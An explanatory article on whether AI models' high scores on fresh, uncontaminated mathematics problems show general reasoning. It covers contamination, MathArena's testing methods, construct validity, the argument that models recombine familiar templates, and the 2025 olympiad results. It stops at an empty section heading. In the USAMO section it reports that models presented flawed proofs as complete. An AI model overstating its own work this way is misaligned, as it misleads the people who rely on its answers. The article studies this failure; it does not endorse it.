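# Whether high scores on genuinely fresh problems prove general reasoning

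## Fresh problems, general reasoning and the steps between them

In tests of AI language models, a fresh problem is one whose text and solution were not available to the model during training. For example, the questions of a mathematics olympiad held in July are fresh for a model whose training data ends the previous winter. Developers and commentators often cite high scores on fresh problems as evidence that a model can reason. Such scores rule out the most damaging explanation, that the model had seen the answers, but people disagree about what else they show. Sceptics argue that a new problem may still be solvable by combining familiar methods in a new way, in which case success on it would reveal little about how the model would handle kinds of problem it has never met.

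### Training, cutoffs and contamination

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer sets these numbers by training the model on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model guesses the next fragment of each passage, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. After enough training, the model can continue almost any sort of text, including a half-written solution to a mathematics problem. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and makes the successful ones more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check a numerical answer. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) credit reinforcement learning for the strength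 of current models on questions with a single final answer, but add that it does not carry over to proofs, where the argument can be wrong even if the last line is correct.

A problem that is fresh for one model may not be fresh for the next, because each model has its own training cutoff, the date after which nothing published entered its training data. Ma and colleagues list cutoffs of 1 June 2024 for OpenAI's o3, 1 July 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 1 January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2024 was fresh for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but Gemini may have trained on its problems and their published solutions.

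Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, and it spoils a test the way a leaked exam paper does. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) points out that a test set has to be independent of whoever takes the test. Once that independence fails, the score may reflect memory for answers instead of skill. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect public web pages, including some that contain test questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can memorise part of an answer or something closely related to it, and that years of effort to raise the score on one popular benchmark will favour techniques that happen to suit that benchmark.

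One way to estimate how much earlier exposure to problems inflates a model's marks is to compare its marks on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Ma and colleagues collected 145 proof problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, generated one proof per problem from each of three models, and asked experts with olympiad or similar experience to mark the proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 on the 116 problems from before its cutoff and 1.72 on the 29 from after it, a gap of 1.01 points. The gap was 0.44 for o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1.

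These figures are rough, and Gemini's is probably too high. The models did comparatively well on the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, and all 36 of its problems predate Gemini's cutoff. Without them, Gemini's gap shrinks to about 0.8. Much of the remaining gap comes from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, where Gemini's average fell from 3.12 on earlier papers to 1.00 on the six problems of 2025. Those six were just as fresh for o3, but its average rose from 3.71 to 5.17. With only one proof per problem, chance alone can change an average of six marks considerably. All three models did worse overall on the newer problems, which could be due to contamination or to harder papers in 2025.

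### Four ways for a problem to be fresh

The simplest way to guarantee that a problem is fresh is to use one written after the model's training cutoff, so that neither the problem nor its solution can have been in the training data. A similar older problem may still have been. Contest organisers screen their questions for originality, but when Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) searched the web for *MathArena*, they found similar versions of 8 of that year's 30 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) questions, some on ordinary question-and-answer sites. For the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), they found 1 in 30. Most were among the easier questions, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. The guarantee also won't hold for the next generation of models, which will have a later cutoff.

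Keeping questions secret prevents accidental contamination for longer than using newly published ones, though only while the secret holds. The owners of a private benchmark such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, keep the questions off the web, so models with different training cutoffs can take the same test. But outsiders have to trust the results because they cannot reproduce them, and Balunovic and colleagues object that owners may give some organisations access and not others. It therefore matters whether a benchmark has a held-out set, a part that the model's developer has never received. The MathArena team searched for published problems similar to those on the AIME, but outsiders cannot do this for questions they are not allowed to read.

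A third approach is to have a program write the problems. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built generators for 44 tasks, from sorting lists to Sudoku, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. They calculate that if the training data contain fewer than 10¹² instances, the chance that a generated problem exactly matches one of them is below one in a thousand. But such a program produces new numbers for an old kind of problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a stack of disks must be moved between pegs without setting a larger disk on a smaller one, the generator varies the number of disks, the letters that label the pegs and the starting arrangement, and one short procedure, which appears in many textbooks, solves every version. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee rules out only the memorising of exact instances, and they want to measure general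 strategies learned from similar problems. Old kinds of problem can still be hard for models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the ten hardest tasks.

Problems that nobody has solved offer a stronger guarantee against memorisation than secret problems do, because there was no solution for the model to memorise. However, the statement of an open problem has usually been in print for years, along with partial results and failed attempts, so only the solution is fresh. The literature may already have contained all the necessary pieces, which the model only had to combine. Sometimes a problem that everyone lists as open already has a solution in a paper that few people read.

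### How MathArena tests models on new contests

MathArena, a project of researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, routinely uses the calendar method. When a contest releases its problems, the team copies them out, checks them by hand for errors and gives them to the models within hours or at most a few days. Balunovic and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a company would update its model in that interval, because training takes much longer. Each model runs with its developer's recommended settings and attempts every question four times, and its score is the average over all attempts. The leaderboard also includes models released after the contest but marks them with a warning.

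When the answer is a number or formula, a parser converts the model's answer into a symbolic expression and tests whether it equals the correct one. A second language model judges the same answer, and a person checks any case where the two disagree. A contest has only 30 or 40 questions, so a few parser errors could change the models' ranking. Human graders mark proofs. They first write a marking scheme, because contests do not usually publish theirs, and then two graders independently mark each anonymised solution. For the 2025 IMO, the team added a selection stage in which each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament to choose which to submit. The software that sets a model's tools, number of attempts and way of choosing an answer is called a harness, and a score always reflects the model and the harness together.

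The project's 2025 paper covered seven competitions, 162 problems and more than 50 models. The project also measures contamination better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it uses human results to adjust for changes in difficulty from one year to the next. If human entrants at a given rank scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, the 2024 exam was easier, and models should score higher on it too. Many models beat their expected scores on the 2024 AIME even after this adjustment, often by 10 to 20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview did so by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller on the HMMT, a less famous competition.

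The warnings on the leaderboard apply to its top result. GPT-5 led the combined table for four final-answer contests of 2025 with 91.3%, but OpenAI released it in August, months after all four had taken place. A late release removes the guarantee that makes the method attractive, which is that the model could not have trained on the problems. It is not evidence of contamination, though, because a model's training cutoff usually falls well before its release.

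### From marks to an ability

Psychologists and educational researchers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed one of the most influential approaches. He breaks the interpretation of a score into a series of inferences and asks for evidence for each. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists the four he originally distinguished: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implication. For an olympiad, they are roughly as follows.

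| Inference | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | the marks | a true score for the work | Other competent graders would also give these proofs 30 points |
| Generalisation | that score | similar problems | The model would do about as well on next year's paper |
| Extrapolation | similar problems | other kinds of task | It would also do well at physics, or at an unfamiliar puzzle |
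| Implication | performance across tasks | an ability | It can reason |

(The word "generalisation" is a trap here. In machine learning it usually means a model's capacity to cope with new data of any sort; in Kane's scheme it covers only the modest step from one set of problems to others like them.)

Using fresh problems mainly helps with generalisation, because a score on leaked problems is a poor guide to the score on new ones. A score can also be unreliable because the sample is small. MathArena treats each answer as an independent trial with success rate p and computes the standard error as √(p(1−p)/N), where N is the number of answers. For GPT-5 on the AIME, with p = 0.95 and N = 30 × 4 = 120, this gives a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points. That interval is too narrow for predicting the score on next year's paper, because the 120 answers come from only 30 questions, each attempted four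 times. If all four attempts at a question always gave the same result, N would in effect be 30 and the interval would double to ±7.8 points. More reassuringly, Balunovic and colleagues found correlations above 80% between the rankings of models on the AIME, the HMMT and a third contest, so these contests measure much the same thing, whatever it may be.

Even a fresh question can have a guessable answer, so the scoring method needs its own justification. Balunovic and colleagues warn that models can reach a correct final answer by spotting a pattern or by brute-force enumeration. Final-answer scoring, which marks only the number or formula, would give full credit for either. Proof grading avoids this problem by marking the whole argument, but it requires human judgement. When Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their proofs to more than one expert, the marks were within one point of each other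 87.5% of the time.

Using fresh problems does not help show that a model's ability extends to other kinds of problem. Knowing that a model had never seen an olympiad problem, for example, does not help predict how it would handle a legal dispute. Even within contest mathematics, accuracy can differ widely between subjects. Averaged over all the models in MathArena's breakdown, it was 68.6% in number theory and 48.8% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims that someone might base on a system's success at IMO problems. It finds it reasonable to claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. The claim that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning is much weaker, according to the paper, because human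 reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, 2025) takes from Kane the general rule that a broader inference needs more extensive evidence.

Implication is the hardest of the four to support, partly because it is unclear what "reasoning" refers to. Freiesleben criticises Kane's approach because it examines the inferences people draw from a score but offers little help in working out what the ability is. He prefers the nomological network, an older idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to particular tasks. In the standard psychological theory of human abilities, for instance, reasoning correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. A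 reasoning benchmark for models should then correlate with tests of working memory and not with tests of something unrelated. He notes that some studies suggest models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In such a case either the tests are faulty or the human theory does not fit language models, and he would usually suspect the tests first. But a skill may well correlate with different abilities in a machine, so his argument depends on how closely "reasoning" should keep its human meaning.

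### What "general reasoning" could mean

Test-makers seldom settle such questions in advance. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 18.5% targeted reasoning. Of all the benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

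When an ability has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. A test on fresh problems rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't define what reasoning is. Two definitions are in common use, and speakers often switch between them without saying so.

In the weak sense, general reasoning is the ability to solve new problems of a known kind, such as next year's AIME after this year's, or a Sudoku grid that no one has printed before. In the strong sense, it is the ability to work out solutions to unfamiliar kinds of problem across subjects. This resembles Salaudeen and colleagues' distinction between a criterion, which a test can measure directly, and a construct, which it can measure only through proxies. Accuracy on new AIME questions is a criterion. Establishing it requires sound marking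 and a large enough sample of fresh questions that represent the whole range, which methods like MathArena's nearly provide. Reasoning in the strong sense is a construct, so it requires evidence from many kinds of task, including some for which the model had no method ready, and an argument that one ability explains success on all of them. Salaudeen and colleagues describe a similar move from narrow to broad claims about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score can be used as evidence that a system answers hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, that it answers specialised science questions in general, or that it has reasoning abilities that reach beyond any human specialism.

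The border between the two senses depends on how finely problems are divided into kinds. A model that has read thousands of old contest papers meets almost nothing unfamiliar at an olympiad if "competition combinatorics" counts as one kind, but nearly every good olympiad problem is unfamiliar if each new combination of ideas counts as its own kind. The choice depends on which methods the model already had and how far the new problem is from them, which can't be determined from dates and secrecy. For most leading models, only the developer can inspect the training data.

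## The argument that familiar templates are enough

Sceptics accept that no model has seen next July's olympiad questions, but they doubt that solving them requires new methods. A template is a known method paired with the kind of problem it solves. A model that has absorbed enough templates might solve a new problem by recognising its kind and applying the usual method. James Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes a detailed case along these lines. It discusses benchmarks in general, but four of its points combine into an argument about fresh problems.

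### The argument, premise by premise

Training gives a model methods as well as answers. According to Fodor, reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer, imitate reasoning steps from their training data and combine them using rules of thumb learned during reinforcement learning.

A question can also have new details but a familiar form, like the generated puzzles in BeyondBench. Fodor gives the example of SciEval, a set of science questions including some newly generated by a program. GPT-4 got 65% of the fixed physics questions right but only 26% of the generated ones. Fodor doubts that generating questions solves the problem, because a model can still learn their form.

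Scoring only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. The FrontierMath paper says that the benchmark's problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replies that this may be true for people but not for models, which might reach the numerical answers by elaborate guesswork.

Finally, a method that relies on superficial features can fail when those features change. Fodor cites an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on logical deduction problems generated by a program. BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the same program, but its accuracy dropped sharply on problems from a different program, almost to chance on the harder ones. Both programs sampled the same space of problems, and people could not see any overall difference between the two sets. BERT had relied on statistical quirks of the first program, which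 a test using only new problems from that program would not have revealed.

A model could therefore score high on fresh problems without having learned how the problems work. Fodor draws the stronger conclusion that language models lack robust reasoning. That conclusion requires evidence about how current models work, but much of his evidence comes from BERT, GPT-3 and GPT-4. He acknowledges that when he was writing, in February 2025, reasoning models were too recent for much independent evaluation. His point about numerical answers also doesn't apply to proof grading. He relies heavily on odd failures, such as models that make mistakes when a question includes an irrelevant detail. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, although it agrees with Fodor that excellent performance on one type of task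 does not justify assuming broad abilities.

Several other writers make versions of this argument. Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that models succeed because people have already solved most of the problem by structuring it and supplying the training data, leaving only simple computations. The "Future of AI" chapter of François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained model as a fixed database that handles patterns very similar to its training data well but adapts poorly. The essay *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* argues that human intelligence involves creativity as well as mechanical recombination, and that AI lacks this creativity. In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems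 by somewhat ad hoc means, some of which can be traced to similar tricks in the training data. Tao considers this ability valuable but doubts that current tools can reach genuine general intelligence.

### Three claims that sound alike

Writers who say that a model "only uses familiar methods" do not all mean the same thing. They may mean that it fills in one known template, that it joins several known methods, or that it never finds a new one. A small problem shows the difference. The task is to prove that among any five points in a square with sides of length 2, some two are at most √2 apart. The usual solution cuts the square into four smaller squares with sides of length 1. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two), two of the five points must lie in the same small square. The diagonal of that square is √2 by Pythagoras' theorem, so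 the two points cannot be further apart than that.

Someone who has seen the same problem with ten points and a larger square can solve this one by filling in a template. Someone who knows the pigeonhole principle and Pythagoras' theorem, but has never seen them used together, has to recombine known methods. Someone who had never met the pigeonhole principle in any form would have to come up with a new method.

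| Claim | Which problems the model solves | What its solutions look like | Whether success spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single template: it fills in one known method | Those with a close published relative, however hard people find them | Short and standard, with a near-twin in the literature | Only to subjects with their own stock of templates |
| Recombination: it joins several known methods | Those without a close relative but with familiar steps; fewer as the number of steps grows | Every step has a source, but the order or setting is new | To other subjects if the skill of choosing methods is general; not if the model learns it subject by subject |
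| No new method: it never finds a step that known methods cannot supply | None that require such a step, however many attempts it makes | Experts can trace everything to earlier work | As far as known methods go, in any subject |

Fodor cites GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic questions. This lowered accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points, so most of the models' success did not depend on the exact original wording. Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy by up to 65 points, though by only 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. This suggests that many models were matching questions to templates by surface features. The test does not show whether a model could find a new method, because school arithmetic does not require one.

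The same confusion can mislead defenders of the models. A solution that combines four known methods for the first time refutes the claim that the model used a single template on that problem, but not the claim that it used no new method. The claim that models recombine known methods is also compatible with an occasional new method, unless the claim is that they do nothing else.

### Counting the combinations

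Suppose that contest mathematics uses 1,000 techniques and that a hard problem requires five of them in the right order. If techniques can repeat, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Each of the 8 billion people alive would have to write about 125,000 solutions to provide one for every sequence. A model could not store them all either. One with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or about a sixtieth of a bit per sequence. A table of stored solutions therefore cannot explain how such a model does well on problems from across this whole range.

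A model could easily store the 1,000 techniques, but that doesn't explain how it chooses among them. A program that tried a million sequences a second would need about 32 years to try every five-step sequence. If it could narrow the options at each step from 1,000 to 10, only 100,000 sequences would remain, and it would finish in a tenth of a second. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in narrowing the options. Fodor attributes the narrowing to heuristics, which may be right, but a heuristic that works on problem after problem has to respond to something in the problems, perhaps their structure or perhaps a surface cue like the ones BERT used.

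A sceptic can object that many of the 10¹⁵ sequences make no sense. If only five techniques sensibly follow any given one, the number of sequences falls to 1,000 × 5⁴ = 625,000, which would fit in a table. Contest problems may well come from such a restricted set, since problem setters want solutions that a teenager can find in an afternoon. But someone who knows to use the pigeonhole principle must still decide where to cut the square. Cutting along the two diagonals also gives four pieces, but two points in the same piece can then be 2 apart, and the proof fails. The count therefore rules out a table for arbitrary combinations, but finding out how many combinations contests use requires studying contests.

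### Block's machine and Shieber's reply

Philosophers have debated a much larger table, which Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) for the Turing test, where a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each further sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine would answer any question sensibly, including ones the judge had just invented, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers.

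Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent, because how the behaviour is produced also matters. He considered the objection that the machine would have to be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation has 100 of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and added that it might be physically possible if matter is infinitely divisible. A sceptic about language models cannot rely on either possibility, because the dispute about fresh problems is over what existing programs do on existing hardware, and the list would not fit on that hardware.

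Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, based his answer to Block on this limit. He accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks how long a conversation must be before no physical object could hold the table. From the size of the universe and the smallest volume that could store a bit, he estimates that the universe could hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with each character and passes 10²⁰⁰ at around 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of talk. Even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would still become too large within five minutes of conversation. He adds that the table would not fit even if matter were infinitely divisible, because current physics limits the information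 any region can hold.

Shieber also has to generalize from the conversations a judge has held to those the judge might have held, since a machine could store answers to a few particular questions. He does this by random sampling. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it would succeed in more than 75% of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

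His reasoning applies to the 1,000 techniques. A model of 2 × 10¹² bytes has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are 10¹² sequences of four techniques, so the model could store 16 bits about each, but there are 10¹⁵ sequences of five, more than the model has bits. The sampling argument applies less well because it requires a random sample from the whole space. Olympiad questions sample only the kinds of problems that olympiads set, so success on them supports a general ability only for those kinds of problems.

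Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved that passing the test is enough for intelligence. His storage limit excludes tables that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but not a compact program that stores 1,000 techniques and a rule for joining them. Block had considered something similar, a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks, and thought it might do as well as most people in a Turing test. He also suggested that the "richness" his machine lacks might have to do with applying abstract principles of problem-solving. Whether a program that recombines techniques would have this richness depends on how it chooses them.

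### Human mathematicians recombine too

If solving problems with known methods is not reasoning, then most mathematicians seldom reason. Students learn standard techniques and practise them on past exam papers, and even research often relies on known methods. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems, of widely varying difficulty, posed by Paul Erdős. He and Tom Adamczewski note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques, even when the combination is new. They add that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

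Recombination therefore covers a wide range of achievement. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that announcements of AI results often omit important facts, including "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom develop this phrase into a spectrum, though people usually treat contamination as all or nothing. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a given solution belongs.

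Solutions to the Erdős problems span much of this range. Scientific American, as quoted by Human Progress, reported that AI had helped to mark about 100 of them as solved since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, but in many cases models combined existing theorems, and in at least two a model produced an original proof with little human input. In January 2026 Tao described a related spectrum, from short solutions that AI found alone using standard techniques to difficult papers in which people did most of the mathematics and AI helped with tasks such as code and references. Results tended to be less difficult or novel when AI had contributed more.

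That pattern did not last. By August, Adamczewski and Bloom could point to AI solutions of three problems that were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. One was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. They call these solutions a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful research. The single-template claim hardly applies to such results. The no-new-method claim may still hold, because a problem's fame and difficulty do not show that its solution contains a new method. Experts have to read the proof closely to find out.

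### Dense and thin coverage

The comparison with people shows that recombination can be reasoning, but sceptics have a stronger argument that a model which recombines well in one subject may not do so in another. Contest mathematics may be unusually well covered by the training data, with decades of past papers, several solutions to most problems and whole books on individual techniques. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, olympiad problems also have known answers, so a solution certainly exists. In other subjects the methods may be scattered, only partly written down or known only to practitioners.

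A simple model shows how much the supply of worked examples could matter. Suppose a problem requires five choices of method and the solver makes each one correctly with probability q, so it succeeds with probability q⁵. In a subject where worked examples are plentiful, q might be 0.95, which gives a success rate of 77%. In a subject where they are scarce, q might be 0.5, which gives 3%. The solver works the same way in both subjects, but someone who saw only its results in the first would greatly overestimate its success rate in the second.

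The same arithmetic also limits the rejoinder. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will be correct. If a program can check proofs, the solver can identify the correct one, so more computing power can make up for having few worked examples. Tao similarly thinks cleverness works particularly well when combined with strict checking at a scale beyond what individual people can manage. Subjects with few worked examples and no reliable way to check answers would remain difficult.

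Some evidence suggests that coverage matters within mathematics. Tao attributed AI's success to mature theories and textbooks in a talk reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Bloom told Physics World in 2026 that AI seemed to do much better at some types of mathematics than at others and that, as far as he knew, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. But he follows the Erdős problems, which have attracted a great many attempts by AI, and the difference may partly reflect which problems people have given the models. A fairer comparison would give a model the same number of attempts in two fields whose problems are equally hard for specialists, one with many published solutions and one with few.

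### When the argument cannot fail

With enough effort, a critic can find a precedent for almost any solution. If "use induction" or "look for something that stays constant" counts as a known method, then nearly every proof recombines known methods. Every formal proof even consists of standard rules of inference applied to axioms. At that level the argument is true of all mathematics, so it cannot be used to predict which problems a model will fail to solve. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes a similar criticism of the claim that models are "just" pattern matchers. The description is partly true, but people take it to imply that models cannot cope with unfamiliar data, which does not follow.

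Defenders can make their position equally hard to refute by calling every new arrangement a new method and blaming every failure on too little computing time. The solution to Erdős problem 1196 can be used to support either side. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. According to Nature, people who had attempted it began by restating it in terms of probability. A GPT model solved it in its original terms, yet Tao says that the solution implicitly connected numbers and probability. Because neither side said beforehand what would count as new, a defender can stress that the model avoided the usual approach, and a critic can stress the connection to ideas that people had already tried.

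To prevent this, the two sides can agree on how to measure familiarity before the model attempts any problems. They would choose a body of literature published before a set date and list the methods in it, agreeing on how specific a method must be. "Pigeonhole principle" might count, for example, but "think about cases" would not. Experts who haven't seen the model's results would then record the most similar published problem to each new one, and the smallest number of listed methods they think it needs. If the single-template claim is right, the model should solve only problems that closely resemble published ones. If the recombination claim is right, its success rate should fall gradually as problems need more methods. A model that chooses each method correctly 90% of the time, for instance, should solve 81% of the problems that need two methods and 53% of those that need six. A success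 rate that stayed level as the number of methods grew would count against this simple version of the recombination claim.

The no-new-method claim is harder to test like this, because nobody can confirm that every combination of known methods will fail. Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose their problems in advance. From 652 open Erdős problems, Bloom picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and he expected that a solution to any of them would very probably contain important new ideas. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. These results fit the claim but do not establish it. Each model had one attempt per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check, so it could fail after finding the right idea. The selection also left out the famous problems that AI had already solved. Even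 a successful solution might not contain a new idea, since Bloom allows that some of the 68 may have surprisingly simple solutions.

Another approach is to test a system without giving it the known methods. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the mathematician Peter Sarnak's proposal for an AlphaZero Test, a name that recalls the program that mastered chess without studying human games. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. The conjecture limits the size of the numbers in a certain sequence, and Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974 using a large body of modern geometry. A prover that succeeded would have had to develop whatever theory it needed. An ordinary language model could not take the test because its training data already includes accounts of Deligne's proof, so someone would have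 to train a system from scratch on controlled material. Failure would be hard to interpret, since no human mathematician has proved the conjecture under those conditions either.

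## The mathematical olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Mathematical olympiads are useful for examining the template argument because experts publish solutions within days and the marks of several hundred contestants show how hard people found each problem. Between March 2025 and July 2026, the best language models went from scoring almost no marks on fresh olympiad problems to scoring full marks. What that progress shows about reasoning depends on which problems the contests set and how the models solved them.

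### Answers and proofs in spring 2025

The AIME, held each February, requires only whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and GPT-5 eventually got 95% of the 2025 questions right. Balunovic and colleagues found that the top models of that summer, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the top 1% of human participants in the contests studied, but did worse on proofs.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems, all requiring proofs. Hours after the 2025 contest ended on 20 March, the MathArena researchers gave the problems to six reasoning models, including o1-pro, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and experts marked the results. No model scored above 5%, or about 2 points out of 42. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus considered how the models failed more important than their scores.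 Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but every model presented its flawed proofs as complete. This may be partly because training that checks only the final answer does not penalise gaps in the argument.

The models improved within months. In May Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of thought at once, had solved the second USAMO problem. By early July the best public models could solve the first and fourth, according to Greg Burnham (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Later that month MathArena tested public models on the new IMO. Davis and Marcus (2025) reported in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points out of 42, or 31%, and that no other model in that test averaged more than 7.

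Some of this improvement came from the harness. The MathArena team thought the selection stage it had added for the IMO raised the scores significantly. The March test had no such stage, so the rise from 5% to 31% overstates how much the models themselves changed. The two contests also had different problems.

### The gold medals of July 2025

The IMO gives each contestant three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day and up to seven points per problem. In 2025 it had 630 contestants from 110 countries. Five scored the full 42 points, and 72 won gold medals, which required at least 35 points. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35. Both models got full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth.

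Google DeepMind worked with the IMO, whose coordinators marked its model's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. The model read the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The previous year, Google's specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages and then two to three days of computing. OpenAI ran its own test and said that its model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. Former IMO medallists marked the proofs (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

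Official marking makes it much easier to trust that the five proofs deserve 35 points, but Luong and Lockhart point out that the IMO's review did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. Terence Tao declined to comment on any company's own results if it had not disclosed its method before the contest. He said people should be wary of comparing models with each other or with the students without a controlled test.

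Google said it had trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It said it had also given the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and had included general hints on how to approach IMO problems in its instructions. Human contestants prepare in much the same way, so this does not make the result unfair. But the methods were not new to the model even though the problems were, since it had a large stock of well-chosen worked examples. A sceptic who believes that models fill in or recombine templates would expect such preparation to help.

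### Burnham's forecast

Shortly before the contest, Burnham published an assessment of what each possible result would mean. He argued that medals are a poor guide because the mark needed for gold depends on how hard people find the problems, and a contest that is hard for students could happen to suit machines. He cited the hardest problem AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO, an algebra problem that almost no contestant solved. People solve it by proving a series of general properties of an unknown function. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition over and over, producing a long case-by-case analysis that was valid but that no mathematician would want to read. Burnham doubted that this "grind it out" style would help with most interesting mathematics.

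He said that the harder IMO problems require abstraction, creativity and depth in addition to careful use of standard knowledge. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the subject of the problem, creativity means finding something that does not follow from routine use of known material, and depth is the number of steps in the solution. He thought a creative solution would be the most interesting outcome because it would bear on how far AI systems can go beyond their training data. Observers would have to read the solutions to see whether any were creative, since the score does not measure creativity.

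Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal. He gave a 5% chance that one would either produce a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are normally the hardest of each day. For a specialised system like AlphaProof, he put the chance of gold at 70%, nearly all of it from grinding, and the chance of impressive creativity at 5%.

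Two language models then solved problem 3. Taken literally, the event Burnham had called unlikely had happened, yet in August he published Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). He argues that a problem's position is only a rough sign of its difficulty, and that problem 3 was unusually easy for its position in 2025, though this could look like changing his standard after the result.

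### What the six problems required

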